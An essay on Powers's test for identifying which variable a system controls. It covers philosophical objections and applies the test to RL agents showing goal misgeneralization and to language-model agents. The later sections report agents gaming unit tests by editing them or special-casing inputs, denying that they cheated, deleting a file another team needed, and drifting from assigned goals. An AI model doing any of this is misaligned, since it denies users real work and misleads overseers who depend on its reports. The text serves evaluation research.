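| A rock with leaves blowing past it | Moves a leaf farther away | The distance grows by the predicted amount | No control |
| The hands of a clock | Pushes the minute hand ten minutes ahead | The gears carry the hour hand along, and the clock stays ten minutes fast | No control |
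| A roulette wheel | Nudges the ball | The ball stops in a different slot | No control |
| A gun | Moves the target after the shot | The bullet misses | No control |
| A target-seeking torpedo | Moves the ship, then jams the torpedo's sensor | The torpedo follows the ship until the jamming starts | Control |

The rock and the ordinary clock fail the test because disturbances affect them just as mechanics predicts. A clock that sets itself by a radio signal would correct the ten-minute error when the next signal arrived, but would stay wrong if someone shielded its antenna. The test therefore excludes only clocks that don't correct their errors.

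A snake's strike is less clear-cut. Rosenblueth and colleagues count it as purposeful, although it is probably too fast for the snake to correct. If the frog moves after the strike begins, the snake misses, so a single strike fails the test, just as a bullet does. But the snake aims again before its next strike, as a gunner does before the next shot. An experimenter who kept moving the frog would find that the snake corrects its aim over several strikes.

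Later philosophers tried to repair definitions of this kind by adding conditions. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, examines six of them and finds that each one includes systems without goals or excludes systems with them. Many of his counterexamples are pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, and another has a steel bob, so that gravity and a magnet both pull it back to the middle. He argues that making a pendulum more complicated doesn't give it a goal.

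In the last steps of Powers's test, the experimenter looks for a sensor, which none of the six conditions requires. Bedau's pendulums don't have one, and neither does a marble in a bowl. His example of a system with a real goal is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 percent water. The experimenter could interfere with its sensors, which are receptors in the brain that respond to how concentrated the blood is. The test can therefore exclude the pendulums without relying on complexity.

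### What the observer chooses

The phrase "may be interpreted" doesn't specify who does the interpreting. Second-order cybernetics, which Heinz von Foerster and others developed from the late 1960s on, treats observers as part of what they observe. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who were close to this movement, held that purposes belong to an observer's description of a living system and not to the system itself. The same objection applies to the test, because the experimenter chooses the variable, the system's boundary, the observation period and the threshold for control. Another experimenter might choose differently and find a different purpose, or none.

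Powers pointed out that researchers read their own purposes into other people's behavior. In tracking studies, they usually call any distance between the cursor and a mark the participant's "error". But a pilot who wants to lose altitude may hold the artificial horizon above the center mark, and a navigator may steer several degrees east of the intended course to allow for the compass's deviation. Both are doing what they intend, and the "error" is only the difference between the instrument's reading and the one the researcher wanted.

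In the test, observers can propose any variable they like, but they cannot decide whether the system will protect it from disturbances. When a participant keeps two cursors level, an observer who proposes the position of one cursor finds much weaker control than an observer who proposes the gap between them. If the observers swap hypotheses, each gets the other's result. If they still disagree, they can choose a disturbance for which their hypotheses predict different handle movements, and watch together how the participant moves the handle.

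The view that goals exist only in the mind of an observer also has odd consequences. Bedau points out that there would then be no goals without humans, and that an undiscovered animal would have none until someone took an interest in it. An observer's interest also isn't enough to create a goal, since a marble doesn't gain one when someone cares whether it returns to the bottom of a bowl.

Even so, some of the observer's choices affect the answer. An experimenter who watches a slow system for an hour may report that it controls nothing, while one who watches for a week may report that it controls a variable. These reports don't contradict each other, because the system may oppose slow disturbances but not fast ones, and a full description would give the amount of opposition at each speed. Experimenters can also agree on the amount of opposition but disagree about how much counts as control,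 so they should publish the stability factor as well as the verdict. If no available disturbance can separate two variables, such as a fish's depth and the water pressure, the test can't show which one is controlled, and the observer chooses which one to name.

The most serious difficulty for treating purpose as an objective property seems to be where to draw the system's boundary. Cause and effect run in a circle between organism and environment, so an observer could call the environment the controller and the disturbance its reference value. Powers answered this in a short 1988 note, "The Asymmetry of Control", arguing that organisms strongly amplify the effects of their inputs, while environments normally don't.

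In the simple loop with a gain of 30, raising the reference value by 31 units raises the controlled variable by 30, while raising the disturbance by 31 units raises it by only 1. Either change moves the output by 30 units. The controlled variable therefore depends almost entirely on the organism's reference, but the organism's output does not follow the environment's supposed reference in the same way. If the environment amplified as strongly as the organism, as another person can, each would control the other's output.

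Powers shared some of the constructivists' views. He thought that people control the world only as they perceive it, but he saw conflict as evidence of something beyond anyone's perceptions. If one person can keep control only when another loses it, their actions must have regular effects on a world they share. An experimenter who pushes on a variable and meets resistance is in a small conflict of this kind. In "Control Theory and Cybernetics" (1987), Powers offered control theory to constructivists as a way to save their position from solipsism, the view that nothing exists outside one's own mind.

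The objection is strongest when the system is a person who knows about the experiment. A participant who notices that the experimenter keeps disturbing one cursor may take this as a hint and start to protect it. Other observers could repeat the measurement and get the same result, but they would all be measuring a goal that the experiment created.

### Whose purpose the thermostat serves

A thermostat that keeps a house at 20 degrees passes the test, and the experimenter reads off 20 degrees as its reference value. But only the person who turned the dial wanted the warmth. Cruise control also raises the question of whose goal it is. In Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, a driver presses a button at 65 miles an hour, and this speed becomes the system's goal.

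Philosophers distinguish extrinsic purposes, which come from a maker or user, from intrinsic ones, which belong to the thing itself. A knife is for cutting only because people make and use it for that, while an animal's efforts to survive seem to be its own. Nahas (2025) argues in the doctoral dissertation *Organisms as Agents* that cybernetics blurred this distinction by treating organisms as if they were artifacts. On this view, a goal must originate in the agent that has it, and feedback alone doesn't supply one.

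In 1978, Powers made a related distinction between reference signals that a user sets and those that an organism sets for itself. An experimenter can partly check which kind a system has by running the test one level up. If someone gives the occupant of the house a thick sweater, the occupant may turn the dial down to 18, which the thermostat would never do by itself. The occupant is controlling how warm they feel, and the thermostat is one way they do it. In PCT's hierarchy, the thermostat has the same role as the lower-level systems in the occupant's body.

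The origin of the setting still doesn't separate organisms from machines cleanly. Some refrigerators have no dial, only a fixed factory setting. Powers traces people's goals back to inherited "intrinsic reference signals", such as those for the acidity of the blood and the temperature of the brainstem, which people did not choose. The test could show what an unfamiliar device and an unfamiliar animal each control, but not whether either one evolved or came from a factory.

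Nahas looks for the difference in an organism's whole life, and describes agents as systems that pursue a particular way of life through many coordinated activities. Repeated tests could provide evidence about these activities, but deciding whether they form a way of life requires further judgment.

Bedau would also require the behavior to be of value to something. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as it would in any other bowl, but it contributes to a goal because the creature benefits from keeping its balance. A PCT theorist could accept this example and say the organ is the sensor in a larger control system.

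A system can also control a variable without doing any good. A thermostat in an abandoned house may keep heating rooms nobody will use again, and smokers who switch to weaker cigarettes often inhale more deeply, which maintains a nicotine intake that harms them. Both the thermostat and the smokers counteract disturbances, so the test should find control in each case. Anyone who thinks a real purpose has to do some good must show the good separately.

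### Goals that are missing or out of reach

In the 1943 definition, a goal is a relation to another object, and "signals from the goal" guide the behavior. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that the object may not exist. An explorer can search for the fountain of youth, and a cat can wait outside an empty mousehole, but no signals come from the fountain or the mouse.

PCT avoids this problem by placing the goal inside the searcher, as a reference for a perception. The constructivist Ernst von Glasersfeld makes a similar point in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). People looking for misplaced car keys know what they want from past experience, so no future event has to guide them.

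The test is harder to run on such a goal because the explorer has no success for the experimenter to disturb. Blocking a trail will show that the explorer finds another way to the same valley, but not what they hope to find there. The experimenter can learn more by supplying the missing perception and seeing whether the search stops, as when an animal is given free food until it no longer presses the lever. If the cat ignores a bowl of cream but leaves the hole to pounce on a toy mouse, it was probably waiting for a mouse. If an explorer stops at a convincing fake fountain but sets out again after learning of the trick, they wanted more than the sight of a fountain and would have to believe that it was real.

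A system can have a goal that it fails to achieve, and the test may not detect such a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The glass is too unstable to count as controlled, although the patient is plainly trying to drink. An experimenter could pull the arm steadily to one side and see whether the swings center on the mouth again. If they did, the patient would still be correcting the hand's average position. If the patient had lost that ability too, the test would not detect the goal, and the experimenter would have to ask the patient what they were trying to do.

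### Controlling something and intending it

Powers considers consciousness, language and complexity irrelevant to purpose, and he finds purposes even in the enzymes that repair DNA. This use of the word is consistent and matches what the test can measure, which is a state that a system senses and acts to maintain. Intention in the everyday sense usually involves more, because people who intend something can normally say what it is and give a reason for it, and others may hold them responsible.

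A sleeping person keeps their body temperature nearly constant but doesn't intend to. A person can also intend something without controlling anything at the moment, as when they plan to write a will next year. So showing that a system controls X isn't enough to show that it intends X, and a negative test result doesn't rule out an intention.

The test can still help with the difficult question of whether a person wanted an effect or merely expected it. Suppose a factory owner knows that the factory's smoke dirties a neighbor's washing. If the neighbor moves the clothesline out of the smoke, an owner who only put up with the damage will do nothing, but one who wanted it will look for another way to dirty the washing.

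The test is less useful for finding out what people think they are doing. *The Things We Do* quotes an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 reply to Taylor, in which a car follows a man in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior if a mechanism were steering instead of a person. It makes no difference to the test, since the car turns when the man dodges in both cases.

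A court would see a difference, and would also want to know what the driver believed. A driver who mistook the man for a scarecrow would steer exactly like one who was aiming at a man. The experimenter could separate the two drivers by shouting that the figure is a person, because the one aiming at a scarecrow should brake. This works only if the driver hears, understands and believes the warning.

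## Testing agents trained by reinforcement learning

The developers of an agent trained by reinforcement learning choose a reward, but they don't set the agent's reference value directly, as a person does when setting a thermostat to 20 degrees. During training, the agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule (normally a neural network) that turns each observation into an action. The finished policy can run without any reward and may not contain a representation of one.

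Training favors any policy that earns the reward, regardless of what that policy would do in other situations. If the cheese in a maze is always in the top right corner, an agent that goes to the cheese and an agent that goes to the corner earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent in a new situation remains competent but pursues something other than what the reward was for. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. They compare it to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

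The cheese and the corner are rival variables that training never separated. An experimenter can separate them afterward.

### The nine steps in software

The test is much easier to run in a simulation, because the experimenter can copy the agent, save the state of its world and restart from that state.

| Powers's steps | With a simulated agent |
|---|---|
| Define a variable (1) | Calculate it from the simulator's state |
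| Disturb it (2) | Change that state, for example by moving an object |
| Predict the effect without control (3) | Replay the agent's recorded actions under the new disturbance |
| Measure the actual effect and compare (4–5) | Let a copy of the agent react to the same disturbance |
| Find what opposes the disturbance (6) | Compare the copy's actions with the recorded ones |
| Find the sensor and block it (7–8) | Mask part of the observation, or remove a feature inside the network |
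| Conclude (9) | Accept the variable and read off its reference value |

The main advantage is that the experimenter can replay the agent's recorded actions. These actions cannot respond to a disturbance that was absent when the agent chose them, so the replay shows what happens when the agent acts as much as usual but doesn't react to the disturbance.

Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. An agent steers a boat along a channel while a changing current pushes the boat sideways, and the experimenter suspects that the agent controls the boat's distance from the middle. The experimenter records the steering in one run, then replays it under new currents, and the distance has a variance of 1.0. When the agent can react to those same currents, the variance is 0.04. The stability factor is

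*S* = 1 − √(1.0/0.04) = 1 − 5 = −4

which is at the weaker end of the range that Powers typically found for controlled cursors.

Like Powers's expected variance, the replay includes the effect of the agent's own output, but it also works where the effects of output and disturbance don't simply add. The replay can still mislead if, for example, the old steering runs the boat aground in the first minute, because the boat's movement after that depends on the shape of the shore. Shorter replays reduce this problem, as does using a baseline in which the agent acts freely but cannot see the variable.

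When a black rectangle blocks part of the sensor's image, the agent may fail because the picture is unlike anything in its training, rather than because it lacks the information. It is safer to paint over an object with ordinary background and check that the agent still gets around obstacles as well as before.

### Moving the coin

The best-known early experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, worth a reward of 10, was always at the right end beside a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. This disturbance had nearly its full effect on the agent's distance from the coin, so Powers's test of that variable ends at step 5.

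An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often a policy would collect an invisible coin. This measurement does what step 8 requires and supplies a prediction for step 3. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. Without the baseline, the standard agent's result would look like partial success. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

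Evidence from such an agent's internal state suggests that any influence was small. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved their performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested the internal state didn't represent the coin. If so, the agent could not have detected that the coin was in the wrong place or controlled its distance from the coin.

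"Go to the end" is ambiguous, because the agent might be heading for the wall or just moving right. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. Yet the critic, a second part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so anyone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall.

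A machine that only pressed the "right" key would also have gone through the wall 114 times. The agent does more than that, since it gets past obstacles and enemies, but a level where it must first go left to get to the right would be a better test. Moving right also has no natural stopping point, so the agent may be more like a maximizer than a system with a reference value it can reach.

In another of their environments, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This is a useful clue for step 7 because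 it suggests that the agent was responding to the image of a key, wherever it appeared.

### How many unusual levels it takes

Putting the coin in random places in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

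Small proportions aren't always enough, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and the substitute require different behavior in only a fraction *α* of the training levels. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most *α*. In practice, training stops at some distance *ε* from the best possible average score. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, training can therefore end with this policy.

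Standard training needed levels that separate the two goals to make up about 10 percent of the training levels in two environments, one of them a maze with the cheese usually in a corner, and about 1 percent in a third. The researchers also tested algorithms that choose training levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. In the corner maze, all of these algorithms produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels separated the two goals. In a harder task with keys and chests, one of the algorithms did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best possible score from experience.

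An experimenter could use the same kind of search to find informative disturbances for a trained agent. On a level with high regret, the agent does badly by the intended standard. It may be pursuing something else, or it may just be incompetent, so the experimenter would still have to propose a variable and test it.

The result also depends on where the experimenter moves the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents with better training reached it from a larger share of the positions. Others did well in some parts of the maze and badly in the rest, so an experimenter who tried only one new position could have concluded either that the agent's goal was the cheese or that it wasn't.

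### Editing the maze-solving network

In a second study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a maze agent from the 2021 experiments and disturbed the network itself. The agent had been trained with cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked, and the agent reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. Three measures of distance predicted with 82 percent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, as if the cheese had to be close in the image to attract the agent.

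About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers found 11 channels whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent of cases, which is the baseline for interpreting the first result.

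They then changed one of the 32,768 numbers to a large positive value. The agent often walked toward the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This intervention is like making a thermostat's sensor read 2 degrees too high. The result is good evidence because random damage would rarely send the agent to a place the experimenter had picked.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal. In PCT's terms, they seem closer to a perception than to a reference signal. The edited agent behaves as if someone had moved the cheese, which suggests that the edit changes where the agent perceives the cheese to be, but not its goal of reaching it.

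The researchers also blocked the sensor by recording how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracting that change while the agent was running. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding it. But moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must carry the same information. Those parts could act as spare sensors if an experimenter blanked only the 11 channels.

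Later researchers have edited plans as well as perceived locations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers found internal representations of the routes the agent was about to take. Altering these made it form and carry out worse plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model agent by changing its environment and reading its internal activity. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

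### Goals left over from earlier training

Many current systems go through several rounds of training with different rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how this affects an agent's goals. The researchers trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one round of training and 96 had a second, usually with a different object. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first.

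The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in their training required it. The researchers used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Someone who knew only the latest reward would therefore wrongly predict what these agents pursue.

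In Brown and Young's experiments, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to find a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The two groups used different objects and training, so we can't safely use either result to predict a new agent's choices. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and trained each agent only once.

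Reaching one object before another is weaker evidence of a goal than passing the test. The experimenter could strengthen that evidence by swapping the two objects when the agent is halfway to the one it prefers. An agent that was only repeating its old moves would end at the wrong object, whereas one that controls its distance from the preferred object should turn around.

### What other methods assume

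Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behavior to a reward that would explain it. It assumes the behavior is at least roughly a good way to earn some reward. Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why more than one reward may fit. Some rewards, such as a reward and its double, always favor the same behavior, so no disturbance can distinguish them. Others differ only in situations the observer has not seen. On the CoinRun training levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end explain every move equally well, but moving the coin distinguishes them.

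A related method measures how strongly behavior points to a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a candidate goal and consider policies that achieve it to every possible degree but are otherwise as random as possible. MEG is the advantage that the best of these policies has over random guessing in predicting what the system does. For a single choice among *n* options, it is

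MEG = max E[log *π*(*d* | *s*)] − log(1/*n*)

where *π*(*d* | *s*) is the probability that a policy gives to the system's choice *d* in situation *s*, E is the average over the system's actual behavior, and the maximum is over the policies.

In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because its choices are just as predictable.

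MEG depends heavily on the situations in which the researcher measures it. If the cheese is always on the right, a blind mouse that always walks right also scores 0.69, but it scores 0 if the cheese is equally often on either side. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG may not generalize beyond the situations sampled. They suggest that measuring it under interventions may solve this, but leave that to future work. They also found that reaching an easy goal gives little evidence that a policy pursues it. In a small grid world, widening the target from one square to three cut the score of an ideal policy from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies would then succeed by accident. Coins in the agent's path cause the same problem.

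*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses intervention to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because its designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. Similarly, the process of training a policy is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't.

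The test gives the opposite result for thermostats, and for any trained policy that senses and opposes disturbances, because it intervenes at a different time. Moving the coin before training produces a different policy, since training follows the reward, but if developers move the coin after training, the policy still runs to the end of the level. Together, the two interventions show what the developers rewarded and what goal the agent acquired.

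MacDermott and colleagues object that whether Kenton and colleagues' method classifies a system as an agent depends on which variables the researcher labels as "mechanisms". The same mouse is an agent in one description and not in another. The test for the controlled variable doesn't need these labels, although the experimenter still has to choose a variable.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioral measures of goal-directedness depend on disputed definitions of goals and agents, and that measures based on a network's internals assume its goals are stored where researchers can find them. The paper suggests that goal-directed behavior may instead emerge from interaction with an environment. Its criticism of internal measures applies to removing internal features, but not to moving the coin or masking it on the screen, since neither requires the experimenter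 to find a goal inside the network.

### What one passed test leaves out

*Ensoul* (Roachford, 2023), a proposal for building self-organizing technologies, recommends using the same test procedure for artificial and natural systems. It also warns that the test identifies only the variable a system controls during a particular task. The result doesn't show what else the system could control, how to change its reference value, or how to switch it to another variable.

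Roachford sketches two further tests to fill these gaps. In the first, the experimenter examines a system's sensors to work out what it could perceive, and finds how distant in space and time a disturbance can be and still provoke a response. In the second, the experimenter looks for the easiest way to change what the system controls, trying language first, then rewards, then a physical change to a setpoint, and rebuilding the system only as a last resort. Neither test is a worked-out procedure yet, and the proposal reports no experiments with them.

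The maze agent shows that the warning is justified. An experimenter who used only mazes with the cheese close to the fork would conclude that the agent goes to cheese, and would have no reason to suspect that it heads for the corner in other mazes. Testing more widely is hard because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of objects. Brown and Young's 24 objects made 276 pairs, but 100 objects would make 4,950. Even those pairs would cover only the objects that the experimenter had thought to include.

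## Testing language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. When it answers a single question, it doesn't form a control loop. If someone asks how to keep a fish tank at 25 degrees, the model may give excellent advice, but it gets no feedback on the water's temperature, so an experimenter who heats the tank will learn nothing about the model's goals.

The loop closes when the model can act, see the result and act again. For example, a coding agent edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and edits the file again. It senses its surroundings only when a tool returns text, so the experimenter has to give it several more steps after each disturbance. A chat can also form a loop if the user acts as the sensor and keeps reporting what happened.

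Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies Powers's test by name to a language model. But researchers who study cheating and changing goals in agents have carried out parts of it.

An agent's answers about its own goals are unreliable, though asking would be easier than running the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

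### Passing the tests or doing the job

Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected answer. When a coding agent works until the tests pass, the variable it controls might be whether the code does what the user asked or just whether the tests pass. The agent can read the test results directly, but it has to judge whether the code fits the request. Both goals lead to the same code if the tests are correct and thorough, so an experimenter can tell them apart only when the tests conflict with the request.

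Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created this conflict on purpose. They started with 103 hard programming puzzles and 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, and had a language model alter the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version makes one expected answer wrong, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts the correct one, so no ordinary function can pass both. Agents had instructions to put the written specification first, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test.

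The prediction for step 3 is that an agent that kept its code consistent with the specification would pass none of these tasks. For the bug-fixing tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked this by running the known correct fix against the altered tests and discarding any task that the fix passed.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 percent of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. The conflicting tasks are better evidence because an agent could honestly suppose that a test with a single wrong answer shows what the user wants, but could not suppose this of two contradictory tests. Agents may have tried to cheat more often than these percentages indicate, because an agent that tried and failed counts as honest. This might explain why agents cheated more on bug-fixing tasks whose original versions were easier.

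The agents also varied their methods. Some edited the tests, while others wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, counted how often a test had called a function so that the same input could give different outputs, or checked for the exact test case and returned the expected answer. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, used each of these four methods in more than 14 percent of their successful cheats on the conflicting tasks. Step 6 is to look for this kind of variation, in which different actions have the same result. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, so making the tests read-only worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1.

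Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. This resembles step 8, but it isolates the effect of blocking perception less well than covering a cursor with cardboard does, because an agent that can't see a test file also can't edit it.

Passing the tests may also be a means to something else. When Zhong and colleagues let agents quit by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. An agent that cared only about passing would have had no reason to flag the task, since doing so left the tests failing.

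The result also depends on the setting. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles, where it could submit answers but had no tools. An experimenter who used only the puzzles would have concluded that GPT-5 controls whether its code meets the specification, but the bug-fixing tasks alone would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion.

Newer models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models that it had tested on 25 scenarios. This table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports from the same tests:

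| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom are far too large to be chance, but small differences near the top mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

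In one scenario, a user asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It seems to have controlled the amount of free space and ignored whether the deletion hurt anyone. A scenario can distinguish these two variables only when the easiest file to delete is one that somebody needs.

A low score shows that a model rarely took the shortcuts on offer, but not what it was controlling instead. It might have been trying to give users what they wanted, or trying not to get caught. The experimenter could distinguish these goals by varying only how easy the shortcut is to detect.

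### Keeping to a goal over a long run

An agent that starts with the right goal may lose it later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, to give the agent a goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each goal called for different stocks. They then used news articles and emails to pressure the agent toward the other goal, without ever directly telling it to switch.

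The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invested in the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it invested under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. With a system prompt that only stated the goal, agents scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced drift substantially. With that prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

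The score slightly exaggerates drift because Arike and colleagues counted any change in the other direction as zero before averaging their 20 runs. If random variation moved the share up by 0.1 in half of the runs and down by 0.1 in the rest, the average score would be 0.05 even with no drift. That is too small to explain the scores above.

A disturbance in Powers's test acts on the variable itself, as a headwind slows a car. The emails are meant to change the agent's reference value, as a passenger's plea to slow down is meant to change the speed the driver wants. They therefore show how firmly the agent holds its reference value, not which variable it controls.

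Another of their experiments is closer to the test. The agent first pursued a temporary goal, which left more than 95 percent of its portfolio in the wrong stocks, and then had to return to its main goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a version with newer models. When these models took over from a weaker agent that had drifted, many put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues call this a form of drift, but the models may have been controlling what they bought rather than what they owned. An experimenter could check by adding some of the wrong stock to an otherwise correct portfolio, since only an agent that controlled what it owned would sell it.

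BioBlue, a set of tests that Roland Pihlakas and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures whether language models can keep quantities near a target, as a body does with its temperature. In some scenarios the models began well, then abandoned the target and kept increasing a quantity, or regulated one quantity and neglected another. An experimenter who watched only a short run would have found a reference value that the model did not keep. The experimenter should therefore repeat the same disturbance late in a long run.

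An agent that fails to correct a disturbance may be unable to. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. It measures each ability a task needs separately, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities in the whole task. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. Suppose an agent sells a stock it shouldn't hold in 90 runs out of 100 when someone points out the error, but in only 60 when nobody does. Inability can account for 10 of the 40 failures in the second case, and the other 30 need another explanation, such as the agent not looking or not caring.

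*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* likewise tests ability before it changes the environment. It also checks whether the agent's internal activity contains information about the goal before and after the agent reasons about its next move. That check could help with step 7.

### A stockroom with a false display

This hypothetical example shows how the whole test might work on a language-model agent. An agent runs a stockroom with instructions to keep 100 boxes of gloves in it. Each morning it reads the number of boxes from a stock display and can order more. It can also ask a staff member to count the boxes, which costs almost nothing. For simplicity, nobody uses any gloves during the experiment.

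The experimenter first removes 20 boxes and lets the display show 80. If the agent's orders were just replayed from an undisturbed run, the display should stay at 80. If the agent instead orders 20 boxes, it is opposing the disturbance, but it could be controlling either the number of boxes or the number on the display.

The experimenter then makes the display wrong. This table shows how many boxes three different agents would order:

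| Situation | Controls the displayed number | Controls the boxes but trusts the display | Controls the boxes and has them counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 boxes gone, display shows 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No boxes gone, display shows 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 boxes gone, display shows 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 boxes gone, display shows 100, a staff count of 80 is in the morning's data | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Falsifying the display alone can't distinguish an agent that cares only about the display from one that cares about the boxes but trusts the display, because both behave the same way. The staff count in the last row makes it possible to distinguish them. It should appear as one more number in the morning's data, without comment, so that the agent decides for itself what to do.

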